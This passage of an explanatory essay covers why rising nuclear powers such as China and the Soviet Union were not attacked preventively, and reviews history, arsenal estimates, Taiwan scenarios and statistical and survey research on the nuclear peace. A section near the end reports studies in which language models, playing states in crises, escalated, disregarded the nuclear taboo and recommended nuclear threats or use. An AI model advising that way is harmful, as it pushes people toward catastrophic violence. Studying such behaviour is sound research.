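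Other officials were less relaxed. George Rathjens, of the government's arms control agency, replied that losing two or three of its largest cities would devastate the United States far more than it would China. In a 1963 study, B. F. Jaeger and M. Weiner warned that a Chinese bomb could create political pressure on Washington to limit its response in a war. The Nautilus Institute later published the study as *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability*.

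On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test than for the United States to attack alone and unprovoked. They left open the option of striking the nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason. The president agreed the same day, seven weeks before an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. McGeorge Bundy, who had favoured looking harder at preventive action, sounded out the Soviet ambassador again and found that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

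The test showed that the Americans had understood little about China's bomb program. They had expected a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it contained enriched uranium. The plant at Lanzhou, which American analysts had described as behind schedule, had been enriching uranium since January. Even a fully successful raid on Baotou alone would not have stopped the test.

Fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain American restraint, because China did not yet have nuclear weapons. The Soviet arsenal may have given China some protection, since Robert Johnson warned that Moscow could mistake a bombing raid for the start of a larger war. The other reasons resemble those of 1950: doubt that an attack would work, exposed allies and bases, and the political damage from an unprovoked attack. In 1965, after China's first nuclear test, Nitze, by then Secretary of the Navy,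 and other Navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s.

### Soviet threats in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river. Soviet forces retaliated two weeks later, and fighting broke out again along the border that summer. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, Gerson (2010) argues that Mao meant the ambush as a warning to the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and was building up its forces near China.

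Moscow combined offers of talks with nuclear threats. In June it moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, where they practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed those sites. Soviet officials asked foreign communist parties similar questions. China had dismissed earlier threats, but it began urgent war preparations when the director of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries.

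The CIA estimated that China had a few bombers and fewer than ten DF-2 missiles, which could not reach Moscow. Mao had said the previous November that China was in a sense still a non-nuclear power. Chinese leaders relied instead on the threat of a "people's war", a long conventional struggle involving hundreds of millions of people. That threat worried Soviet leaders, who feared that a Chinese invasion could cut the Trans-Siberian Railway and threaten Vladivostok.

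The crisis does not fit well with the broad claim that even a few vulnerable bombs deter strongly. Most Soviet military specialists did not fear a Chinese nuclear reprisal, because they thought the arsenal would not survive a first strike. American analysts doubted that Moscow could be sure of destroying every weapon. China also had a large army to protect it, as the Soviet Union had in the late 1940s.

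It is also unclear how seriously the Soviet Union considered attacking China. A Soviet defector, Arkady Shevchenko, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, and thinks the threats were meant to get China to negotiate, which they did.

They also frightened China's leaders, probably more than Moscow intended. Mao and most of his colleagues left Beijing in October because they feared that the aircraft bringing the Soviet negotiators might carry nuclear weapons. On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear forces on alert, the only time this is known to have happened. His order covered a type of missile not yet in service. The aircraft landed safely, and talks began on 20 October.

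The original ambush may be the most important part of the conflict for later disputes. China had a tiny nuclear arsenal when it attacked the troops of the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower, and Gerson concludes that nuclear weapons played little part in its decision.

### Living with a small force

China began deploying the DF-5, its first missile able to reach the whole of the continental United States, in 1981. By the 1990s it had about twenty. They stood in fixed silos, had to be filled with liquid fuel before launch, and were kept apart from their warheads. By Wohlstetter's standards this was a poor retaliatory force. China kept it for decades and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

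Those who thought the force was enough argued that an attacker could never be sure of destroying all of it. To keep the chance of retaliation below the 4 per cent threshold from the worked example, an American attack on twenty missiles would have needed about a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one. This assumes the attacker knew about every missile. A 5 per cent chance that China had one more working missile hidden in a tunnel would have crossed the threshold.

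American intelligence estimates suggest that this uncertainty was real. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the Chinese arsenal at between 150 and 360 warheads and thought it could exceed 800 by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. An older overview by the Federation of American Scientists, the research group of Kristensen and his co-authors, had also concluded that the stockpile was about half as large as previously thought.

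However, an attacker may not need to find every warhead. It could hit the silos before crews had fuelled the missiles, or destroy the command links and storage sites. For much of this period, a surprise attack might have succeeded even if a few warheads survived. Chinese planners seem to have expected a warning period in which they could disperse and arm their weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack is still most likely to follow such a warning period. They also judge that no attacker today could prevent all retaliation, because China has launchers in tunnels across large mountain areas.

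### Catching up without a preventive war

The table compares China with the United States in rounded figures. The output figures come from the World Bank and the military spending figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The warhead numbers are estimates of military stockpiles.

| Year | Chinese output at market rates, as a share of American | At purchasing-power parity | Military spending, as a share of American | Chinese warheads | American warheads |
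|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 6% | 20% | 3% | 200 to 250 | 21,000 |
| 2000 | 12% | 35% | 7% | 200 to 250 | 10,500 |
| 2010 | 40% | 80% | 14% | 200 to 250 | 5,000 |
| 2021 | 75% | 120% | 35% | 350 | 3,700 |
| 2024 | 65% | 130% | 31% | 600 | 3,700 |

Whether a power transition has taken place depends on how China's GDP is compared with that of the United States. China overtook the United States in the mid-2010s at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China and so is the better guide to how many soldiers and ships the government can pay for at home. Market exchange rates better reflect what a country can buy abroad. At those rates China was still well behind in 2024 and had lost ground since 2021, partly because the dollar had risen.

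Military spending is just as hard to compare. The United States spent $954 billion in 2025, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), far more than any estimate SIPRI has made for China. But China now spends more than the United States on military equipment, according to a Washington consultancy's calculation reported in CBS News's *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026).

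China's output grew long before its warhead count did. If a vulnerable arsenal tempts a declining power to attack, the temptation should have been strongest between about 1995 and 2010. China's economy was growing at about 10 per cent a year, and the country had few missiles that could reach the United States. The Soviet Union was gone, so the United States had no other great rival. Copeland also considers a militarily dominant state most dangerous when it faces decline. Yet the United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001.

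No public record shows American leaders in those years weighing a preventive war on China, as some of their predecessors had weighed one on the Soviet Union. Many of the relevant papers remain secret, so this is only weak evidence that nobody raised the idea. A simpler explanation than deterrence is that American leaders in the 1990s did not think their country was in decline. Companies profited from Chinese growth, and many officials hoped that trade would make China more liberal or at least more co-operative. By the late 2010s, when Washington settled on treating China as its main rival, China had already done much of its catching up.

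American governments were still willing to consider preventive action elsewhere. They considered bombing North Korea's nuclear sites in 1994 and invaded Iraq in 2003. Unlike those two countries, China could hit the United States with a nuclear missile, which fits the explanation that nuclear weapons deterred an attack. But China's enormous army and population of more than a billion may also have deterred one. Eisenhower's question about what a victor would do with a ruined Soviet Union applied to China too.

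An archive with no discussion of attacking China could mean that deterrence worked so well that nobody bothered to write the option down, or that nobody ever wanted to attack. American restraint during China's fastest growth is therefore only weak evidence for the nuclear explanation, much weaker than the records of Kennedy's restraint in 1961 and 1962.

### The arsenal in 2026

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. In the SIPRI yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the combined military stockpiles of the nine nuclear-armed states at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026. China has about 6 per cent of the total, but its arsenal is growing faster than any other.

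The biggest change is in the number of missiles that can reach the United States. Since 2020, China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields, and it is adding about 30 for older liquid-fuel missiles in the mountains. It now has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, although many of the silos may be empty. The Pentagon thinks more than 100 of the desert silos contain missiles. SIPRI puts the number in the hundreds, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though they may have missed it.

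In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon called China's military build-up "historic" and said it had made the United States increasingly vulnerable (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). It found that production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon has not repeated its 2022 projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but would need to produce more material to go far beyond that.

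China stores nearly all its warheads away from their missiles in peacetime, but it is building early-warning satellites and practising how to launch before incoming warheads arrive. Corruption may have weakened the force. American intelligence reported in 2024 that some silo lids did not open properly, and President Xi Jinping has removed several of the generals in charge of the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would now hand warheads to the military in normal times.

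New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and had never applied to China. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of China's 350 new silos, it would use 700, or 45 per cent of that limit, and have fewer left to deter Russia. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes nuclear competition among the three countries as more volatile than the old competition between two. American advocates of a larger force now cite China's new silos, and without the treaty the United States can put more warheads on its existing missiles.

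### Why China is building

One explanation is that China no longer trusts its old force to survive an attack. American missiles and bombers had become more accurate, conventional weapons could threaten some silos, and satellites had got better at finding mobile launchers. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that had limited missile defences, and it now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of China's old force of twenty missiles would have left only two for those interceptors to stop. An equally effective attack on the more than 400 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues assign to China's intercontinental missiles today would leave about 40.

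The new silos' location and the early-warning satellites both fit this explanation. Kristensen and colleagues note that the silos lie deep inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. Noise and geography limit China's submarines, which might otherwise be the obvious answer.

American officials have often described a race for parity. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) collects their statements, including President Trump's remark in October 2025 that China would equal the United States within five years. Nothing in the known programme supports that forecast. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile. But China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States, so the forecast would be more plausible if China filled every silo and put several warheads on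 each missile.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue for a third reading, that the size of the force has followed leaders' views of who their main enemy is. The arsenal of the 1980s was meant for the Soviet Union, and the same strategy of retaliation needs a larger and more secure force against the United States. This reading is compatible with fear of American counterforce, but it treats the political relationship as a cause alongside the weapons. It helps explain the timing, since American missile defences and accurate warheads already existed in the 2000s, when China built much less.

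Part of the explanation could also be that China wants more freedom to use conventional force. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing weapons with a yield below 10 kilotons, and that its DF-26 missile, with a range of 4,000 kilometres, would be well suited to deliver them. A state that only wanted to retaliate against cities would have little use for a small, accurate weapon that can reach Guam, but a state that expected a regional war might want one to respond to limited American nuclear use, or to threaten such use first.

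Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much each motive counts. The silos and satellites are the most expensive parts of the build-up, and they make most sense as a way to guarantee retaliation. They would also protect China while it fought a conventional war, whether or not it built them for that purpose.

### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan is the most likely way for the power transition between the United States and China to turn violent. China regards the island as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and has deliberately left unclear whether it would defend the island. If it did not, its other allies in Asia might conclude that China now set the rules there, so a war over Taiwan could become a hegemonic war.

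China is the more probable attacker. That fits Organski and Kugler's dissatisfied challenger, but Chinese leaders could also have a preventive motive. They may believe that they are permanently losing Taiwan, or that their economy will soon stop gaining on the American one. If they expect the local balance to keep improving, Copeland's theory implies that they have a reason to wait. The commitment problem makes a settlement difficult in either case. Beijing cannot convincingly promise to leave Taiwan alone once China is strong enough to take it, and no government in Taipei can bind its successors not to seek formal independence.

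Nuclear weapons did not prevent smaller attacks in the area. Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, when the United States had nuclear weapons and China had none. Burr and Richelson report that Mao authorised a full nuclear weapons programme during the first of these crises. China did not invade Taiwan itself, but it also lacked the ships to do so.

Today mutual deterrence probably rules out a deliberate nuclear first strike by China or the United States, and any attempt by either to overthrow the other's government by force. It is much less likely to prevent a blockade, the seizure of a small island or a cyberattack. An invasion falls in between. Beijing might risk one if it thought fear of nuclear war would keep Washington out, and Washington might intervene because it thought Beijing had the same fear.

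This is Schelling's contest in risk-taking, and the side that cares more about Taiwan has the advantage. China sees the island as its own territory, so many people assume it cares more, but American leaders would also be thinking about Japan, South Korea and their other allies. Each government can only guess how much risk the other would accept, and a wrong guess could start the war.

Once fighting began, either side could escalate in ways it had not planned. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is probably sincere in most circumstances, but the Pentagon thinks Beijing would consider breaking it if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Chinese officials have also said privately that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on their nuclear forces. The United States could make such an attack by accident, because China's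 DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

A more secure Chinese arsenal could reduce this danger. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that leaders who worry less about losing their missiles may be less likely to overreact. In October 1969, when China had only a few vulnerable missiles, the arrival of a diplomatic delegation was enough to make its leaders put their forces on alert. A more secure arsenal might also make China's leaders more willing to start a conventional war, but nobody knows whether it would.

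China stores warheads apart from its missiles, which adds another risk. In a crisis over Taiwan, crews would have to move warheads to the missiles before the force was fully ready to retaliate. American satellites would probably detect some of this activity. Commanders in Washington would then have to decide whether China was protecting its deterrent or preparing to attack, knowing that the weapons would be harder to destroy once the crews had finished.

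## Statistical and experimental tests

Archives can show why Kennedy did not attack the Soviet Union, but not whether he would have attacked a similar country without the bomb. Political scientists try to answer such questions by comparing many pairs of states, some with nuclear weapons and some without. They usually count in pair-years, so two countries observed for ten years make ten pair-years. For each pair-year, they record whether the two countries had a war or a militarised dispute, which can range from a threat of force to full war.

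### No wars in 805 pair-years

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states across the whole international system. He found that war was less likely between two nuclear-armed states than between other pairs, though smaller clashes were more likely. When only one state had nuclear weapons, both disputes and wars were more likely.

Beiser-McGrath (2020) reports in *Separation and Rare Events* that Rauchhaus's data contain no wars in the 805 pair-years in which both states had nuclear weapons, and 62 wars in the other 454,814 pair-years.

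The nuclear pairs fought no wars in 805 pair-years, but this is weak evidence of deterrence because war between two countries picked at random is very rare. The other pairs fought about once in every 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, the nuclear pairs would have been expected to fight 0.11 wars and had about a 90 per cent chance of fighting none.

Categories with no wars also cause problems for the usual statistical methods. The software can always fit the data slightly better by making the estimated effect larger, so the estimate can grow without limit. This helps explain the claim that pairs of nuclear-armed states are some 2.7 million times less likely to fight, which *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) set out to correct.

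Bell and Miller reanalysed Rauchhaus's data using a method that penalises extreme estimates, and controlled for earlier conflict between the states in each pair. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less likely to have small disputes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more small disputes but not more wars.

Their method has problems too. Beiser-McGrath shows that in the simplest case the penalty amounts to adding half an observation to every cell of the table, so the count for nuclear pairs includes half a war that did not happen. Because there are so few nuclear pair-years, that is enough to make nuclear pairs look more prone to war than other pairs. Bell and Miller's full analysis includes other variables, so the distortion there may be different. Rainey's *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*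 (2016) found that the same penalty often produces smaller estimates and narrower margins of error than even very sceptical assumptions would justify.

The common significance test doesn't help either. In *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, Rainey (2023) applied it to invented data in which a treatment perfectly predicted a thousand outcomes, and the result was not significant. He recommends the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit with and without the effect. Even with this sounder test, Rauchhaus's raw counts give a p-value of about 0.64, which is no significant evidence of a nuclear peace.

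### The Kargil conflict

In 1999 Pakistani troops seized mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought to take them back. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. Scholars usually call a conflict a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, and estimates of Pakistan's losses vary so much that Kargil may or may not qualify. Rauchhaus's data contain no war between nuclear states, but the Correlates of War project, which keeps the most widely used list of wars, includes Kargil. A count based on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's figure of more than a thousand deaths, which Bailo and Goldsmith cite in *No paradox here?* (2021), would also include it.

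| Counting rule | Wars between nuclear states | War rate compared with other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus's count | 0 in 805 pair-years | Zero |
| Half an observation added to each cell | 0.5 in 806 | About 4.5 times as high |
| Kargil counted as a war | 1 in 805 | About 9 times as high |

One disputed death toll changes the result this much, so the result cannot support a claim of near-perfect protection. The last row also does not establish that nuclear weapons make war nine times more likely.

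Scholars also disagree about why India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control during the Kargil war. Paul Kapur quotes the Indian army chief of the time, who said political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks Pakistan's nuclear weapons held India back, but concedes that he is inferring this without a clear public statement from Indian leaders. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter. Kargil was a fight over mountain posts, and nuclear deterrence could fail to prevent a conflict of that kind but still prevent a war for primacy.

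### Finding a fair comparison

Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010. Twenty-five of these pairs had no militarised conflict, including allies such as France and Britain and states with little to fight about, such as China and Israel. The non-nuclear pairs are an even worse guide to what the superpowers would have done without nuclear weapons, because most are pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little reason to fight.

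Nuclear pairs averaged 0.25 on Bailo and Goldsmith's conflict scale, which runs from 0 to 6, while non-nuclear pairs averaged 0.01. India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the nuclear pairs' total score but only 2 per cent of the nuclear pair-years.

A fairer comparison starts from disputes, since two states in a dispute have something to fight about. In the data Kroenig and Trager used to test the stability-instability paradox, nuclear states had 46 militarised disputes with each other between 1950 and 1992, none of which became a war by the usual definition. If one in twenty such disputes would normally have become a war, and each was independent of the others, the chance that none of the 46 would do so was about 9 per cent. If the normal rate was one in ten, the chance was below 1 per cent.

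The absence of war looks more impressive when counted this way than it does in Rauchhaus's table. But the result depends on how likely these states would have been to go to war without nuclear weapons, which the statistics were supposed to show.

### States do not get the bomb at random

Governments that expect conflict have more reason to build nuclear weapons. Their later conflicts may therefore come from the disputes that led them to build the weapons, in which case a simple comparison of states with and without nuclear weapons makes the weapons look more dangerous than they are.

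Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that predict whether a state will build the bomb but should not affect fighting in any other way. They found that nuclear weapons raise a state's diplomatic status but have little effect on whether it fights. When Fox and colleagues reran the published code in 2020, they got the same estimate of the effect on Gartzke and Jo's measure of diplomatic recognition. This confirms the arithmetic but does not test the assumption that the chosen factors affect fighting only through nuclear weapons. That assumption is hard to satisfy because wealth, technology and dangerous neighbours can affect both nuclear programmes and wars.

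If nuclear weapons raise a state's standing, its rivals may concede more without a fight. Gartzke and Jo's result is therefore compatible with a large effect on bargaining, even though the number of disputes hardly changes.

The evidence from crises is somewhat clearer. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and corrected for two possible sources of sample bias. They found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but that the opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to serious violence.

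Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reached a compatible result using Bell and Miller's data. Their finding that nuclear states start more disputes depended on including every pair of states and treating them all as comparable. It became much weaker under other assumptions, but the finding that other states are less likely to target a nuclear-armed state held up.

Bailo and Goldsmith built an artificial comparison for each rivalry by combining pairs of states in which at most one had nuclear weapons. They chose the combination so that its history of conflict matched the rivalry's before both rivals had the bomb, then checked whether the real pair fought more than the comparison afterwards. India and Pakistan did after 1990, but China and India did not after 1988, nor did the United States and North Korea after 2006, though that last pair had few years of data.

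The method needs a long record from before both states had nuclear weapons, so it can't cover the United States and the Soviet Union, or the United States and China. For these pairs, Bailo and Goldsmith could only plot conflict over time. In both, conflict rose just after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not clearly jump again when the second state acquired them, and it later fell a long way. This pattern is consistent with mutual deterrence, but also with almost any other explanation of the Cold War.

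### Nuclear weapons and shifting power together

Few statistical studies examine both nuclear weapons and a change in the balance of power. The best available ones treat a nuclear programme as the change.

*Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) examined how nuclear programmes relate to the outbreak of armed conflict across countries. The risk of attack rose as a state came closer to having a weapon. It dropped sharply once the state had one, though not below the risk for states that had never tried to build one. Beardsley and Asal also found that states with nuclear programmes were more prone to crises.

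The commitment problem would produce this pattern, but so could worsening relations with a rival. States may speed up a nuclear programme because relations are getting worse, and worsening relations can lead to an attack with or without a programme.

*Unfair fights*, a study of nascent nuclear capability and preventive conflict, uses a bargaining model and statistical evidence to argue that preventive conflict is more likely when one state starts out much stronger than the other, because the stronger state can be surer of winning and expects to suffer smaller losses. If so, the approach to parity that worried Organski and Kugler is not especially dangerous. The result fits Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq better than it fits the Cold War, and it would help explain why the United States never attacked a Soviet Union whose army could overrun Western Europe.

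In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either when the two had fought before, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policies were far apart. A shift in power therefore seems to be most dangerous when the declining state already sees the rising one as an enemy. Britain's calm response to the rise of the United States fits this pattern, although it fell outside the study and involved no nuclear weapons.

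Attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, so Fuhrmann and Kreps also counted cases in which a state seriously considered one. But historians can find only the deliberations that were recorded and made public. American plans against China's nuclear sites are easier to study than Soviet ones because the United States has opened more of its files. Some of the attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, also took place during wars that had already begun, so they offer little evidence about whether a nuclear programme can cause a war.

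All these studies measure the danger while a state is getting its first nuclear weapons. There are hardly any cases from the later period, when both sides have arsenals and one side's economy or army is catching up.

### Could the long peace be chance?

*Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Aaron Clauset, 2018) tested whether the years since 1945 have been unusually peaceful, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The deadliest quarter of these wars came about once every 6 years until 1939, and about once every 13 years after that.

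Clauset then simulated a world in which nothing had changed. Wars began at random at a constant average rate, and their sizes came from a fixed distribution in which huge wars were rare but possible. Quiet periods like the one after 1945 were fairly common, as were violent periods like the one from 1914 to 1939. Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

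This does not show that the peace was luck, because large wars are so infrequent that even an important fall in their risk might take more than a century to show up in the data. Most of the wars in his data also did not involve two nuclear powers, so a change in relations between such powers could easily go undetected.

Hegemonic wars are rarer still. Gilpin's three fall within the 327 years from 1618 to 1945, or about one every 109 years. If they start at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 is about 48 per cent, and it would not fall to 5 per cent until about 2270. Counting the Second World War separately lowers the 81-year figure to 37 per cent, so a gap this long would still be far from unusual.

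In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller separates how often states use force from how large a war becomes once it starts. He finds no steady decline in either. States used force less often after the Cold War ended, but wars did not become less likely to grow very large. Nuclear deterrence alone does not easily explain the timing of the drop around 1990, because the superpowers had already been able to destroy each other for decades.

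Even if the pattern of war definitely changed after 1945, the cause would still be uncertain. John Mueller, for example, argues that the memory of the World Wars would have kept the great powers at peace even without nuclear weapons.

### Shifting power in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the shortage of cases, because a researcher can repeat the same situation many times and change one feature at a time.

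In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley tested the commitment problem with volunteers who played for money. They bargained over how to divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley varied how likely the game was to continue. A greater chance of another round led to more wasteful outcomes, as his model predicted, although people often expect repeated dealings to encourage co-operation.

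Fearon's formula is consistent with this, because a state that cares less about the future has less reason to fight to prevent its own decline. In the worked example, the declining state attacked when each state valued the next period at 0.9 of the present one. If the declining state valued the next period at only 0.5, a war costing 2 would be worth −0.6 to it, and it would prefer peace.

Tingley's result is good evidence that real people respond to shifting power roughly as the model predicts, and that confusion or a sense of fairness does not stop them. It supports the first half of the nuclear explanation, that shifting power creates a danger of war. The second half, that fear of retaliation removes this danger, is much harder to test in an experiment, because no researcher could make a volunteer lose a hundred times the value of one round of the game, let alone suffer a loss comparable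 to a nuclear attack.

### Surveys and the nuclear taboo

Part of the restraint since 1945 may come from a nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. American officials who rejected preventive war usually had both moral and practical objections. Survey experiments can separate the two by giving randomly assigned groups different versions of the same story.

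In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. When nuclear and conventional weapons were both 90 per cent likely to destroy it, 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance of success was 70 per cent, and to 51 per cent when it was 45 per cent.

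In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described to survey respondents a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. When the bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion if it was conventional and 56 per cent if it was nuclear. When a nuclear strike would kill two million, 48 per cent still preferred it.

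The drop from 67 to 56 per cent roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" mattered by itself. The aversion is real but small compared with the effect of military usefulness or American casualties. Public opinion would probably not stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons and could argue that they would save American lives.

The respondents were ordinary people answering a hypothetical question, with no responsibility for the result. Eisenhower and Kennedy had received briefings on the likely deaths and knew that they might have to give the order. The surveys also come from the 2010s, so they don't measure how strong the taboo was in 1950.

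Neither story included an enemy who could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The surveys are therefore useful for measuring moral restraint, since deterrence cannot explain the answers, but they provide no direct evidence about deterrence.

### Crises played by language models

In 2026 researchers also simulated nuclear crises using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of people. In Kenneth Payne's simulation, models led opposing states through a crisis over many turns. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that threats in his simulation provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield, and that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew.

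Jensen and colleagues tested language models on single decisions instead of a running game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

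All five runs of a model gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible.

These simulations provide almost no evidence of how leaders would behave in a power transition. A model does not face the consequences of a war, and its play may resemble deterrence theory because its training data included a great deal of writing on nuclear strategy. The simulations also cannot replace wargames with human experts, though those have their own flaws. In a US–China wargame without nuclear weapons, which Jensen and colleagues also summarise, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The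 results matter for governments that want to use such models as advisers, but that is a separate question from why the Soviet Union and China rose without a great war.

### Possession and survivability

Nearly all the statistical studies classify a state by whether it has nuclear weapons, but the narrow claim is about whether those weapons would survive an attack. Most of these data treat China in 1969, with fewer than ten missiles, the same as the Soviet Union in 1985.

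Kroenig and Trager studied 624 pair-years among nuclear states from 1950 to 1992, calling a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a dispute in 10 per cent of years and unstable pairs in 4 per cent. After adjusting for trade, distance, democracy and conventional strength, they estimated that stability raised the yearly chance of a dispute about tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, but the margins of error around those two figures are very wide and overlap almost completely.

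The main result held without the superpowers, India, and Pakistan, so it does not come only from the most famous rivalries. A separate test showed no sign that states more likely to achieve stability were simply more quarrelsome. But the researchers could not find a suitable instrumental variable, so a hidden common cause remains possible.

Their main measure is reach. A state qualifies if it has a missile submarine, or a missile or bomber with enough range, even if an enemy could destroy those weapons first, so Wohlstetter's ten exposed bombers would have qualified. Two stricter versions that also consider the number of warheads or kinds of delivery system gave similar results. Neither accounts for how well the silos were hardened, whether the submarines were being followed, or whether an order to fire would have got through.

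Kroenig and Trager's theory also leaves out wars driven by an expected shift in power, which matter most here. In their model, a state can launch a nuclear attack only after a conventional war has begun, and neither side expects the balance of power to change. When one side could disarm the other, both avoid conventional war because they know it would turn nuclear. A declining state that feared the future might instead attack before it lost this advantage. They also count disputes of any size, so clashes among stable pairs could increase even if there were no hegemonic wars.

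The clearest case of a rising power gaining a secure second strike is the Soviet Union around 1970, but the same years brought arms-control treaties, better spy satellites and a general improvement in relations. Even with better data on warheads, no statistical method could determine whether the second strike or one of these other changes kept the peace, because this is a single change in a single rivalry. If a great power lost a secure second strike and a declining rival saw it happen, that would provide a second kind of evidence, but there is no confirmed case.

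Survivability also has to be measured from the attacker's point of view, because a leader bases decisions on what he believes. A scholar using American estimates of Soviet silo strength from the 1980s would record a much safer Soviet force than one using Soviet documents, for the same missiles in the same year.

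## Comparisons with other transitions and rival explanations of the peace

The Soviet Union is the best-documented case of a rising power with nuclear weapons, but it may not have risen far enough to test power transition theory, depending on how one measures national power.

### Did the Soviet Union catch up?

Researchers mostly use two measures of national power. One is economic output, which Organski preferred because a government can turn wealth into soldiers and weapons when it needs them. The other is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. A country's CINC score is the average of its shares of the world total in six categories: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

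The Soviet Union overtook the United States in CINC score but not in economic output. NDU Press's *Contemporary GPC Dynamics Matrix 2025* gives 1980 scores of 0.17 for the Soviet Union and 0.13 for the United States. Estimates of Soviet output in the 1970s, its best decade relative to the United States, range from a little over 40 to about 60 per cent of the American figure, well below the 80 per cent at which power transition researchers usually say parity begins.

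The measures disagree because the Soviet Union was strong in the things CINC counts, with more people and more soldiers than the United States. According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), it also passed the United States in military spending and in iron and steel production in the early 1970s. CINC has no category for technology or productivity, and military spending raised the Soviet score even though it strained the economy. Chan points out in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* that the index had the Soviet Union ahead just before it collapsed.

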